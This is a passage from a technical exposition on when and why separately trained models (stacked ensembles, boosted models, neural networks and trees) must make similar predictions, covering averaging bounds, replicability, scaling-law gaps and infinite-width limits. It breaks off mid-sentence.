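A simpler argument is that two accurate models must agree because both are close to the truth. It uses zero as the lowest possible error of the midpoint predictor, which gives D ≤ 2·MSE(f₁) + 2·MSE(f₂). This bound works well when both errors are tiny but fails when the labels are noisy. Suppose every label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the input. The best possible model always outputs 0.5 and has an error of 0.25. For two models with an error of 0.251, the simpler argument gives D ≤ 1.004, which doesn't restrict predictions between 0 and 1. The averaging argument gives D ≤ 0.004, a typical difference of at most 0.063. Both models must output nearly 0.5 on most inputs, even though neither can predict the labels.

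The averaging argument works directly for linear models, because the average of two linear functions is linear. So in the earlier example of height in centimetres and inches, any two near-minimisers must compute nearly the same function, whatever their coefficients.

The averaging argument does not apply to the four-corner example of Marx and colleagues, in which four equally accurate linear classifiers disagreed on half the data. Those classifiers output only 0 or 1, so the average of two of them is not another such classifier. With squared error and linear functions that can output any number, the same data have a single best solution, the constant 0.5. Near-minimisers then agree closely, though they are useless for telling the two classes apart.

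Representing the average of two networks or two trees of a given size usually takes a larger model, so the bound requires another step for networks and trees. In stacking and gradient boosting, the average of two predictors belongs to an easily described set of weighted sums.

### Stacking

Stacking combines separately trained base models with a weighted sum, choosing the weights by least squares. Eaton and colleagues describe a version that splits the training data into k parts and trains one base model, of any type, on each. The theorem treats the base models as independent random draws from a fixed distribution, so they could also share one training set and differ only in their seeds. The theorem also assumes that the weights minimise the population error exactly, which leaves out errors from fitting the weights to a finite sample.

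Suppose one run draws a set G of k base models and another draws a set G′. The stacked models f₁ and f₂ are the best weighted sums of their own sets. Their average is a weighted sum of the 2k models in the pooled set, so the bound applies with H as the set of all such sums:

D(f₁, f₂) ≤ 2(R(G) − R(G ∪ G′)) + 2(R(G′) − R(G ∪ G′)),

where R(G) is the lowest error that any weighted sum of the models in G can reach.

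The next step is to average over the random draws. All 2k base models come independently from the same distribution, so their order carries no information, a property called exchangeability. One could pool the models, shuffle them like cards and deal them into two hands of k without changing any of the probabilities. Each hand is an ordinary random set of k models, with an expected best error of R̄_k. The pool is an ordinary random set of 2k models, with an expected best error of R̄_2k. Therefore

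E[D(f₁, f₂)] ≤ 4(R̄_k − R̄_2k).

If a stack of ten base models has an expected error of 0.150 and a stack of twenty has 0.145, the expected D between two ten-model stacks is at most 0.02. The bound depends only on how much doubling the number of base models would reduce the expected error, not on how far the stack is from the best error that any number of them could reach. Suppose one base model in a million is excellent. A ten-model stack's error may then be far above that best error, but ten more models are very unlikely to include an excellent one, so doubling helps little and two runs still agree.

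Eaton and colleagues also proved that no smaller factor than 4 works for every problem. In their example, each base model equals the target plus its own noise, which has variance σ² times the target's average square and is uncorrelated with the target and with the noise of the other models. Scale the target so that its average square is 1. The best weighted sum of k distinct base models gives each the same weight, 1/(k + σ²), and has an error of σ²/(k + σ²). Two stacks with no base models in common contain the same amount of the target, which cancels when one subtracts their predictions, so they differ only in noise:

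D = 2kσ²/(k + σ²)².

With k = 9 and σ² = 1, each stack has an error of 0.100, and the best combination of all 18 base models has an error of 1/19, or about 0.0526. Doubling the number of base models therefore reduces the error by about 0.0474. The bound on D is four times this gain, or about 0.189, and the actual D is 0.18, which is 3.8 times the gain. In general this ratio is 4 − 2σ²/(k + σ²), which approaches 4 as the noise shrinks. The bound is loose only to the extent that the midpoint predictor has a higher error than the best combination of the pooled models. Here the midpoint's error is 0.055, which is close to 0.0526.

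### Gradient boosting

Gradient boosting builds a model in rounds from simple components called weak learners, such as very small trees. It starts by predicting 0 for every input. In each round, it finds the weak learner that correlates best with the current errors y − f(x), then adds the multiple of it that most reduces the squared error. After k rounds, the model is a weighted sum of k weak learners. The average of two boosted models is also a weighted sum of weak learners, so the bound applies with H as the set of all such sums.

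The shuffling argument fails for boosting because each weak learner depends on the ones before it. Eaton and colleagues instead compare both runs with f*, the best weighted sum of weak learners, and ask how quickly boosting approaches its error. With the weak learners scaled to have an average square of at most 1, they state that

D(f₁, f₂) ≤ 32τ²/k + 2(Σε_t² + Σε′_t²).

Here τ is the smallest total absolute weight needed to build f* from weak learners. Real training uses a finite sample to search for the best weak learner in each round and may miss it. The shortfalls from the highest possible correlation in round t are ε_t in the first run and ε′_t in the second. If every shortfall equals ε, the second part of the bound is 4kε², which grows with the number of rounds. Longer training can therefore drive the bound to zero only if the searches become more accurate.

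The 1/k rate conflicts with a known result about this procedure, which signal-processing researchers call matching pursuit. *Sharp Convergence Rates for Matching Pursuit* (Klusowski and Siegel, 2023) gives a set of weak learners for which the root-mean-square distance to the target falls only about as fast as k^(−0.182), even when every search is exact. The squared error then falls at about k^(−0.36), much more slowly than 1/k.

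The gap is in the proof's lower bound on how strongly some weak learner must correlate with the current errors. If the current model f has a squared error E above that of f*, the proof uses a bound of E/(2τ). The bound that holds in general is E/(τ + τ_f), where τ_f is the total weight needed to make up f. Plain boosting can build up large weights that partly cancel, which makes τ_f much larger than τ.

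This leaves the 1/k bound without a valid proof for plain boosting, but it doesn't prove that two runs can disagree by more than the bound. In Klusowski and Siegel's construction, each round has only one best choice, so two runs with exact searches would be identical. For exact searches, combining the midpoint argument with the best proven error rate still gives a bound on D that shrinks to zero, but at a rate of about k^(−0.36). Making this bound ten times smaller takes roughly 560 times as many rounds, instead of ten times as many.

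One small change that restores the faster rate is to refit all the weights after each round. *Optimal Convergence Rates for the Orthogonal Greedy Algorithm* (2021) calls this the orthogonal greedy algorithm, and its squared error above the best approaches zero at a rate of 1/k. Practical boosting usually adds only a fraction of each step. Klusowski and Siegel show that any such shrinkage improves the worst-case rate, though the best exponent they give for the squared error is about 0.61.

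Eaton and colleagues also analyse a variant based on the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, and the problem with plain boosting doesn't affect it. The user fixes a total weight τ in advance. In round t, the procedure scales the current model by 1 − 2/(t + 1) and adds 2/(t + 1) times the chosen weak learner, which it has first scaled to a total weight of τ. The model's total weight therefore never exceeds τ. For squared error, the bound is

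D(f₁, f₂) ≤ 64τ²/(k + 1) + (4τ/(k + 1))(Σε_t + Σε′_t).

The shortfalls now enter as an average, so a constant shortfall of ε adds less than 8τε however long training lasts. The constant 64 is so large that the bound is uninformative for the first 15 rounds, because two models with total weight τ can never have a D above 4τ². With τ = 1 and exact searches, guaranteeing D ≤ 0.04 takes 1,599 rounds. A smaller τ gives a stronger guarantee but may worsen the predictions, because both runs approach the best model within the weight limit and a better one may lie outside it.

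### Other losses

The argument extends to any loss that is strongly convex in the prediction, which is a much weaker requirement than strong convexity in the parameters. A network's loss can have ridges and valleys as a function of its weights and still be bowl-shaped as a function of its output. Setting λ = ½ in the earlier definition of strong convexity, with two predictions p₁ and p₂ in place of two parameter settings, gives

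L(midpoint) ≤ ½L(p₁) + ½L(p₂) − (μ/8)‖p₁ − p₂‖².

Rearranging and averaging over the distribution gives the bound of Eaton and colleagues,

D(f₁, f₂) ≤ (4/μ)(R(f₁) + R(f₂) − 2R(f̄)),

where R(f) is the expected loss of model f and D is now the expected squared distance between vectors of outputs. Squared error has μ = 2, which makes the factor 4/μ equal to 2, as in the midpoint identity. If a class contains the midpoint predictor, two models within ε of its best loss satisfy D ≤ 8ε/μ. The stacking bound becomes (8/μ)(R̄_k − R̄_2k). The first term of the Frank–Wolfe bound becomes 64Lτ²/(μ(k + 1)), where L limits how quickly the loss's slope can change.

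The usual loss for classifiers, minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, only partly meets this condition. With two classes, it is strongly convex in the predicted probability with μ = 1. Two models within 0.001 of the best loss in a class of models that contains their average therefore have D ≤ 0.008, a typical difference of at most 0.09. With three or more classes, the loss is not strongly convex in the full list of probabilities, because it depends only on the probability of the correct class and not on how a model divides the rest among the wrong ones. The same calculation still limits the difference between the probabilities that two models give to the correct class, but it limits differences less tightly for classes that rarely or never occur for a given input.

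### Replicability

*Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues, 2022) defines a much stricter form of agreement. A training procedure is ρ-replicable if two runs on independent samples, using the same random seed, output exactly the same model with probability at least 1 − ρ. Standard training methods usually fail this test, so researchers design special methods to pass it.

Random rounding is one such method. Suppose two teams estimate the share of emails that are spam and get 0.412 and 0.415. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into cells of width 0.1, using their shared seed to decide where the first cell starts, and each team reports the middle of the cell that contains its estimate. The reports differ only if a boundary falls between 0.412 and 0.415, which happens with probability 0.003/0.1 = 3%. To lower this probability to ρ, the teams need estimates that differ by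 at most about ρ times the cell width. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so they need about 1/ρ² times as much data as they would to estimate the share to within one cell width. Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that this factor is unavoidable for such estimates.

The shared seed is also essential. Suppose a procedure must report whether a coin favours heads. As the coin's true probability of heads rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the probability that the procedure answers "heads" rises continuously from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so for some coin it is exactly one half. Two independent runs on that coin agree only half the time. With a shared seed, the point where the answer switches can differ from seed to seed, so for any particular coin, only a few seeds make two runs likely to disagree. *Replicability and stability in learning* (Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2023) showed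 that for many learning tasks, the probability that runs without shared randomness produce identical outputs stays below some limit less than 1.

Some simple problems cannot be learned in a strictly replicable way with any amount of data. One is learning a threshold on the real line, where a classifier labels a number x as positive if it exceeds some value a. Two samples might lead to thresholds of 0.500 and 0.503, which give different labels to only 0.3% of inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, but strict replicability still counts this as a failure. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2025) therefore studies weaker requirements. The table gives approximate sample sizes for learning with noisy labels, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and terms that matter less for complex classes. α is the allowed error above that of the best classifier in the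 class, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

| What must match when two runs share a seed | Labelled examples needed |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (ordinary learning) | d/α² |
| The label of any one given input, with probability 1 − ρ | d/(ρ²α²) |
| All but a share ρ of the labels, with probability 1 − ρ | d/(ρ²α²) |
| The whole function, if both runs also share about d/α unlabelled inputs | d²/(ρ²α²) |
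| The whole function, with no shared inputs | Impossible for some classes with d = 1 |

The method for matching individual labels also relies on averaging. It trains about 1/ρ² classifiers on separate samples and records the share that label each input positive. A random cut-off from the shared seed then turns these shares into labels. Two runs' shares for the same input typically differ by about ρ, so the cut-off rarely falls between them. It is difficult to ensure that these labels also form an accurate classifier. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (Zhang, 2026) solved this for finite and countable sets of inputs. The number of examples needed, up to a constant factor, is d/(ρ²α²) + log(1/β)/α², where β is the allowed probability of missing the accuracy target. This removed an extra term of 1/(ρ²α⁴) from the earlier bound of Hopkins and colleagues.

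For a finite class of M classifiers, one of which labels everything correctly, ordinary learning needs about log(M)/ε examples to reach an error of at most ε. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues, 2026) proved that strictly replicable learning can need nearly (log M)^(3/2)/ε. When the seed is fixed, a small sample often cannot distinguish the true classifier from its close neighbours, so the procedure must usually give the same output for all of them. The same holds for the neighbours' neighbours, and so on, until one output has to be used for classifiers too different for it to be accurate on all of them.

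*Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* (Zhang, 2026) then showed that the number of examples needed in the worst case is, again up to a constant factor, (log M)²/(ερ²) + log(1/δ)/ε, where δ is the allowed probability of missing the accuracy target. With log M = 100 and ρ = 0.0001, the first term is ten billion times the number of examples needed for ordinary learning, ignoring constants. A procedure that knows the distribution of inputs in advance can do the same with about (log M)^(3/2)/(ερ) examples plus the same second term.

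Hopkins and colleagues proved that even their weaker replicability requirements need shared randomness, whereas the bounds of Eaton and colleagues need none. One reason is that the replicability results concern how many examples are needed to learn any distribution, while the averaging argument assumes that both runs have found near-minimisers. The other reason is that the models produce different kinds of output. If an input's label is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a classifier must still choose one, and chance differences between samples decide which. A model trained with squared error can output 0.5, and the averaging argument shows that near-minimisers must stay close to that value on most such inputs. Converting their outputs to labels with a cut-off of one half makes the predictions unstable again.

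## How network size and tree depth limit disagreement

The averaging argument requires a class of models that contains the average of the two models' predictions. Representing the average of two neural networks or two decision trees usually takes a larger model, so Eaton and colleagues compare both with the best model of twice their size. If doubling the size would barely lower the best achievable error, two models with close to the lowest error for their size must make similar predictions.

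### Building the average

The one-unit networks f₁(x) = ReLU(x) and f₂(x) = ReLU(x − 1) have the average ½ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(x − 1), which bends at 0 and 1. A single ReLU unit bends only once, so no one-unit network can compute this average. A two-unit network can compute it by combining the units from both networks, each with an output weight of ½.

The same construction works for any two networks. Let F_n be the class of functions that ReLU networks with at most n internal units can compute, with any feedforward wiring. To average two functions f₁ and f₂ in F_n, we can place their networks side by side, connect both to the same input, and have the output add half of each. The combined network has at most 2n internal units, so the average lies in F_2n, a property called midpoint closure. This holds even if the two networks have different numbers of layers.

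Two trees can be averaged into a single tree by grafting one onto the other. Suppose one tree splits on whether a person is over 40 and outputs 0.2 for no and 0.6 for yes, while another splits on whether their income is above 30,000 and outputs 0.4 or 0.8. Attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first gives a tree with four leaves, which store the averages 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. In general, grafting one depth-d tree onto every leaf of another makes a tree of depth at most 2d. Both original trees are constant on each leaf of the new tree, so each leaf can store the average of their outputs.

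Doubling a tree's depth is a much larger step than doubling a network's size. A tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 leaves, while one of depth 20 can have 1,048,576. The best depth-20 tree may therefore be far more accurate than any average of two depth-10 trees, which weakens the bound. The best depth-20 tree's error is also hard to estimate, because with 100,000 training examples, most leaves of a full tree of that depth would receive none.

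### The doubling bound

The midpoint predictor of two networks in F_n lies in F_2n, so the averaging bound applies with H = F_2n. If both networks are within ε of the best error for their size, each has an error at most R(F_n) − R(F_2n) + ε above R(F_2n), and therefore

D(f₁, f₂) ≤ 4(R(F_n) − R(F_2n) + ε).

The difference R(F_n) − R(F_2n) is the local learning-curve gap. The same bound holds for trees, with depth d in place of n. For other strongly convex losses, the factor 4 becomes 8/μ.

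Suppose the best error is 0.200 with 1,000 units and 0.195 with 2,000, and two 1,000-unit networks each have an error within 0.002 of 0.200. Then D ≤ 4(0.005 + 0.002) = 0.028, so their predictions typically differ by at most 0.17. The same steps apply to two networks with n and m units, with F_(n+m) in place of F_2n.

The bound can be loose because the best model of twice the size may be much better than the average of the two smaller ones. Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let the target be y = (a + b)/2. A tree with one split can use only one coin. The best tree that uses a and the best tree that uses b each have an error of 0.0625, and D between them is 0.125. A tree of depth 2 can predict y exactly, so the bound is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, twice the actual disagreement. The factor 4 is the best possible for stacking, but Eaton and colleagues give no matching example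 for networks or trees.

### How soon the curve must flatten

If errors lie between 0 and 1, the best error can fall by at most 1 in total as the number of units doubles from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on, so fewer than 1/α doublings can lower it by more than α. There must therefore be some size n ≤ 2^(1/α) at which doubling lowers the best error by at most α, and near-minimisers of that size satisfy D ≤ 4(α + ε). This holds for any number of input variables, however complicated their relationship to the target is.

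The resulting guarantee is weak. With α = 0.05, the size could be up to 2^20 (about a million) units, and the guarantee is only D ≤ 0.2 + 4ε. Even with ε = 0, predictions on a scale from 0 to 1 could typically differ by 0.45. With α = 0.01, the size could be up to 2^100 (about 10^30) units.

If the target lies between 0 and 1, even the smallest networks can always predict 0.5, which gives a squared error of at most 0.25. All the doublings together can then lower the error by at most 0.25, which reduces the limit on n to 2^(1/(4α)), or 32 units for α = 0.05 and about 34 million for α = 0.01. The limit still grows exponentially with 1/α. Guaranteeing a typical difference of at most 0.1 requires α = 0.0025 even with ε = 0, and the limit is then 2^100 again.

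The counting argument also shows only that some size has a small gap, and an engineer may use a different size. An earlier result covers most individual sizes, but for a different property. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) studies whether a network's predictions are right on average within every sizeable group of inputs that a small network of k units can pick out. If they are not, adding k + 2 units can correct them and lower the squared error. The predictions of a near-minimiser with n units can therefore be far off on average for such a group only if the best error falls noticeably between n and n + k + 2 units. For any α, the error falls by more than α at no more than (k + 2)/α sizes. With k = 98 and α = 0.01, that is at most 10,000 sizes, or 1% of those up to a million.

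Doubling gives no such assurance about most sizes. Suppose the best error drops sharply at one million units and is flat everywhere else. Adding 100 units crosses the drop only if the network starts at one of the 100 sizes just below it, while doubling crosses it from any size between 500,000 and 999,999. The argument about disagreement cannot use smaller steps, because the midpoint predictor contains a whole second network.

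Błasiok and colleagues avoid the bad sizes by adding a penalty for each unit to the loss and choosing the size with the lowest total. A penalty of α for each doubling in size would similarly avoid sizes where disagreement could be large. At the size with the lowest total, doubling the size can reduce the loss by at most α, because a larger reduction would outweigh the added penalty and lower the total.

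Eaton and colleagues suggest a simpler procedure in which developers keep doubling the model's size, measure its error on held-out data, and choose a size where the error has nearly stopped falling. Developers already have a reason to do this, because while the error is still falling steeply, a somewhat larger model would be noticeably more accurate. But developers who stop early to save money may choose a size where the error is still falling steeply.

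### Flat and steep curves

A flat curve implies agreement even when the error is high. In the earlier stacking example, one base model in a million is excellent. Suppose labels are 0 or 1 with equal probability, an excellent model predicts them perfectly, and every other model always outputs 0.5. A stack of 1,000 base models has about a 0.1% chance of containing a perfect one. Doubling the stack lowers its expected error by only about 0.00025, so the expected D between two runs is at most about 0.001. Nearly every run outputs 0.5 for every input, although a large enough stack would predict perfectly.

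The curve becomes steep at around 693,000 base models, where a stack has an even chance of including a perfect one. Its expected error is 0.125, and doubling the number of base models lowers this to 0.0625, so the bound on the expected D is 0.25. Separate runs do disagree at this size. Half the time, exactly one of two stacks contains a perfect model and D is 0.25, so the expected D is 0.125.

Models can also agree where the curve is steep, so steepness alone does not show that they disagree. Suppose y is 1 if ten fair coin flips include an odd number of heads, and 0 otherwise. Odd and even remain equally likely unless a tree checks all ten coins, so the best error is 0.25 at every depth up to 9 and zero at depth 10. At depth 4 the gap is zero, and the bound gives D ≤ 4ε. At depth 5 the gap is 0.25, and the bound rises to 1 + 4ε, which is too large to limit disagreement between predictions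 that lie between 0 and 1. Yet near-minimisers of depth 5 agree just as closely as those of depth 4, because any departure from 0.5 adds to a tree's error. Both trees must therefore stay near 0.5, and D is still at most 4ε.

### Power laws

Large networks usually improve more smoothly than this as they grow. Eaton and colleagues consider the power law R(F_n) = R* + c·n^(−γ), where R* is the error that remains at any size and γ determines how fast the rest shrinks. The gap is then

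R(F_n) − R(F_2n) = c·n^(−γ) − c·(2n)^(−γ) = c(1 − 2^(−γ))·n^(−γ).

R* cancels, so a high irreducible error does not weaken the bound. The table shows how the gap depends on γ.

| γ | Gap as a share of the removable error, c·n^(−γ) | Reduction in the gap from a model 1,000 times larger | Growth in size needed to halve the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 1.4-fold | 1,048,576-fold |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 2-fold | 1,024-fold |
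| 0.34 | 21% | 10-fold | 7.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 29% | 32-fold | 4-fold |
| 1 | 50% | 1,000-fold | 2-fold |

With γ = 0.1, making a model 1,000 times larger only halves the bound on D, excluding the part due to ε. The typical difference is the square root of D, so its bound falls by only 29%. But when γ is small, each doubling removes only a small share of the removable error, so the gap may be small to begin with.

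Eaton and colleagues give a typical range of 0.05 to 0.5 for the exponent in large networks. These estimates use the measured loss of trained models, which is only a proxy for the best achievable error, and studies usually count parameters instead of units. The best-known study, the Chinchilla study of language models by Hoffmann and colleagues, found an exponent of 0.34, and a replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found 0.35. In the original fit, the part of the loss that depends on the number of parameters N is 406.4/N^0.3392, so doubling a model with a billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.075, while doubling one with a trillion lowers it by 0.0072.

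In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) used about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models to estimate separately how loss falls with width and with depth. They found an exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth, so doubling both roughly halves both parts of the loss. Parameter count grows roughly as width squared times depth, so the same doubling multiplies it by eight. Loss therefore falls with parameter count with an exponent of about one-third, in line with the Chinchilla figure.

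Placing two networks side by side doubles the width but not the depth, so the loss due to limited depth cancels out when comparing networks of the same depth. The remaining gap is about half the loss due to limited width, and it shrinks almost in inverse proportion to width. Making a network 1,000 times wider would reduce the gap about 870-fold but would require about a million times as many parameters.

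These exponents depend on how researchers fit the curve. The total loss falls by a smaller proportion than its removable part, so a fit that leaves out R* gives too small an exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out R* changed the exponent nearly twofold for six Pythia language models. According to the paper, the same problem is likely to affect a published exponent of 0.07, which is near the bottom of Eaton and colleagues' range.

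The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for model size and training data, which implies that doubling a model lowers the loss by the same amount however much data there is. But *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) found that larger models gain more from extra data. R(F_n) is the best error with unlimited data, so a curve measured with limited data may understate the gap.

Videau and colleagues also extrapolated from smaller training runs to three much larger ones. The Chinchilla formula missed the measured loss by 5.2% on average, compared with 0.7% for a formula that includes the interaction. At a loss of 2, a 5.2% error is about 0.10, more than the gap of 0.075 calculated above for a billion parameters. Part of the error would cancel when comparing neighbouring sizes, but extrapolated gaps are still less reliable than extrapolated losses.

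### Cross-entropy and language models

These language-model studies use cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, with the next token as the class to predict. The network computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides the results by their sum to get probabilities.

The theorem as stated does not cover this set-up. Two networks side by side with a single softmax can average the original networks' logits, but this is not the same as averaging their probabilities, so midpoint closure holds for logits and may fail for probabilities. Cross-entropy, however, is not strongly convex in the logits, so two models can have nearly the same loss and very different logits. With two classes, for example, raising the correct class's logit lead from 10 to 20 moves its probability from 0.99995 to 0.999999998 and lowers the loss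 by less than 0.00005.

A similar argument does work if one averages logits but measures disagreement between probabilities. Suppose two models give token c the probabilities p_c and q_c, and let S be the sum of √(p_c·q_c) over all tokens. Averaging the logits gives token c the probability √(p_c·q_c)/S. Whichever token is correct, taking minus the logarithm gives

loss of the averaged model = ½·loss(f₁) + ½·loss(f₂) − log(1/S).

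S equals 1 if the two models' probabilities are identical and is smaller otherwise, so log(1/S) is a measure of disagreement. The averaged model has at most 2n units, so its expected loss is at least R(F_2n). For two models within ε of the best loss for their size, it follows that

E[log(1/S)] ≤ R(F_n) − R(F_2n) + ε.

This also limits the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens. The expected square of that difference is at most twice the right-hand side. If the Chinchilla fit described the best achievable loss and training were perfect, the typical value of the difference would be at most 0.39 for models with a billion parameters and 0.12 for models with a trillion.

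### Fixed architectures and normalisation layers

F_n includes every possible wiring, so a near-minimiser's loss must be close to that of the best network of any design with n units. Eaton and colleagues therefore describe their result as one about training with architecture search. Engineers usually fix the design in advance, but the bound still applies if one compares each network only with others of the same design, provided midpoint closure holds for that design.

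Closure holds for ordinary fully connected layers. Two networks of the same depth and width, placed side by side, form a network of the same depth and twice the width, with zero weights on all connections between the two halves. Convolutional layers, which image networks use, work the same way with twice as many channels.

Some normalisation layers make two networks affect each other when they are placed side by side in a larger network. Batch normalisation avoids this by rescaling each unit separately. Transformers instead use layer normalisation or similar methods, which rescale a whole vector by its overall size. Suppose the vectors in two networks have root-mean-square values of 1 and 3. Each network on its own would rescale its vector to 1. In a combined network, the shared root-mean-square value is √5, or about 2.24, so the two halves are rescaled to 0.45 and 1.34. Fixed weights cannot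 correct this, because the ratio changes from input to input. Normalising each half separately solves the problem, but the class of larger networks must then include designs that do this.

### Do trained networks come close to the best?

The bound is useful only if ε is small, and nobody has shown that gradient descent generally finds a network close to the best of its size. Błasiok and colleagues also assume that the network is close to the best, and state that their result does not apply to specific training algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent. They note that training on each example only once, as is common for language models, amounts to minimising the population error directly, but this does not show that training gets near the minimum.

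A measured learning curve is not enough to establish that the bound on disagreement is small. Let T_n be the error of trained networks with n units. The bound is D ≤ 4(T_n − R(F_2n)), but an experimenter who trains networks with 2n units measures T_2n, which may be well above R(F_2n). If training works poorly for the larger networks, the measured curve can look flat even though the bound is large.

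The measured curve can be used under a weaker condition. Suppose one trained network with 2n units is at least as accurate as the averaged predictions of two trained networks with n units. By the midpoint identity, D is four times the amount by which averaging two networks' predictions lowers their error, so D ≤ 4(T_n − T_2n), whatever the best achievable error is. Experiments that compare ensembles with larger single networks test this condition.

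Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, studied networks whose hidden weights stay at their random starting values, so that training only fits the output weights, with a penalty on large ones. They proved that, for a fixed total number of hidden units, one large network has a lower expected error than an ensemble of smaller ones if the penalty is well tuned. When each network has more hidden units than there are training examples, the error depends almost entirely on the total number of units. An ensemble of two small networks is then nearly as good as one network of twice the size, so the doubling bound is almost exact. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) also found that ensembles of fully trained networks performed about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters.

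The condition does not hold in other experiments. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of parameters among networks and found that several medium-sized networks often had a lower loss than a single large one.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found a larger shortfall in language models trained on only 200 million tokens. With standard training, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. The best achievable loss cannot rise with size, because the larger network could copy the smaller one and leave its other units unused. When the penalty on large weights was about 30 times stronger than usual, the loss fell steadily with size, with an exponent of 1.02, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. However, an ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a loss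 below that limit. By this estimate, a 900-million-parameter network made of three separate parts has a lower loss than any single model that the same training method could produce, however large.

Kim and colleagues also trained a 300-million-parameter model on the original data mixed with text generated by an ensemble of eight such models. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for their best ordinary training at that size. Ordinary training was therefore at least 0.21 above the best achievable loss for this size. With ε = 0.21, the cross-entropy bound allows the probabilities that two models give to some set of tokens to differ typically by 0.65, even if the learning curve is flat.

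A lack of data probably explains much of this shortfall. The 300-million-parameter models had less than one distinct token per parameter and were trained on the data 16 times, whereas the Chinchilla study recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Ensembles kept their advantage in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but that is only about five tokens per parameter for a 300-million-parameter model.

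## Why very wide networks depend less on the random seed

The doubling bound concerns the best networks of a given size, whether or not training finds them. A separate theory analyzes gradient descent and shows that a network's random starting weights matter less as the network gets wider. This theory also relies on averaging, but over the units inside one network.

### Averaging over hidden units

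Consider a network with one hidden layer of N units whose output is the average of their contributions,

f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x),

where wᵢ and aᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit i. Suppose the units are roughly independent and that one unit's contribution, aᵢσ(wᵢ·x), has variance s² across seeds. The average of N such contributions then has variance s²/N. The expected D between two runs is twice the variance, or 2s²/N.

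With s² = 1 and N = 100, the expected D is 0.02, so the two runs' predictions typically differ by about 0.14. With N = 10,000, the expected D is 0.0002 and the typical difference is about 0.014. The weights do not get closer as the network gets wider. If each weight has a standard deviation of 1, the same weight typically differs by about 1.4 between runs at either width. Similarly, two opinion polls can sample entirely different people and still produce similar percentages.

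The units are independent before training because each has its own random weights. Training then links them. For squared error on an example (x, y), gradient descent changes aᵢ in proportion to (y − f(x))·σ(wᵢ·x). Only the factor y − f(x) involves the other units, and it depends on them only through the average over all units, which is already nearly the same for every seed. Each unit therefore moves almost as it would in an infinitely wide network. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) describes the units in the infinite-width limit as statistically decoupled, interacting only through averages that have become deterministic. Mathematicians call this lasting near-independence "propagation of chaos". Training can change s², but after a fixed amount of training the variance still falls roughly as 1/N.

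### Two infinite-width limits

The factor in front of the sum determines whether seed dependence disappears as the network gets wider. If the factor is 1/√N instead of 1/N, the untrained network's output has variance s² at every width, so even very wide untrained networks compute different random functions when their seeds differ.

The factor also determines how far the hidden units move in training. With a factor of 1/√N, each unit only has to move by about 1/√N to change the output by a fixed amount, because the small changes in N units add up. With 1/N, each unit has to move by an amount that doesn't shrink with width.

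| | Factor 1/√N | Factor 1/N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of the untrained output | s² | s²/N |
| Movement of each hidden unit | About 1/√N | Does not shrink with N |
| Features in the infinite-width limit | Fixed at their starting values | Learned from the data |
| Trained function in that limit | Can still depend on the seed | Deterministic |

Researchers call the 1/√N case the neural tangent kernel limit. The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on input x′ changes the prediction on input x. It is the sum, over all parameters, of the product of the two predictions' derivatives with respect to each parameter. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that, as width grows at a fixed depth, the kernel approaches a deterministic value and stays there throughout training.

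Even with a deterministic kernel, a trained network can retain part of its random initial function. Suppose there is one training input, x₁, with target 1, and one new input, x₂. Let K(x₁, x₁) = 1 and K(x₂, x₁) = 0.5, so that training changes the prediction on x₂ by half as much as the prediction on x₁. One run starts with predictions of 0.6 on x₁ and −0.2 on x₂. Training adds 0.4 and 0.2, which gives 1 and 0. Another run starts at −0.4 and 0.4, and training adds 1.4 and 0.7, which gives 1 and 1.1. Both runs fit the training example perfectly, but their predictions on the new input differ by 1.1.

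Subtracting each network's initial function from its output fixes this by making every run start at zero. Both runs then predict 0.5 on x₂. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023) made this subtraction in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* when they analysed networks with fixed features.

The 1/N case is the mean-field limit. The maximal-update parametrisation, or µP, extends it to deep networks by scaling the weights and learning rates so that features keep changing at any width. The initial function shrinks to zero as width grows, without any subtraction, and the infinitely wide network's prediction at each point in training is deterministic. In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) found that predictors calculated from this limit had lower loss on benchmark datasets than predictors based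 on fixed features.

Eaton and colleagues point out that tangent-kernel analyses focus on a single training trajectory and do not directly address whether separate runs agree. But a deterministic limit implies agreement. If the expected squared distance between a trained network and the limit function is v, the expected D between two independent runs is at most 2v.

### How the variance changes during training

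At finite width the kernel also varies slightly from seed to seed. Suppose again that there is one training example, with target y, and that the features are fixed. After training time t, the remaining error is y·e^(−Kt), where K is the kernel's value on that example. If K has mean 1 and variance κ/N, the variance of the prediction is approximately

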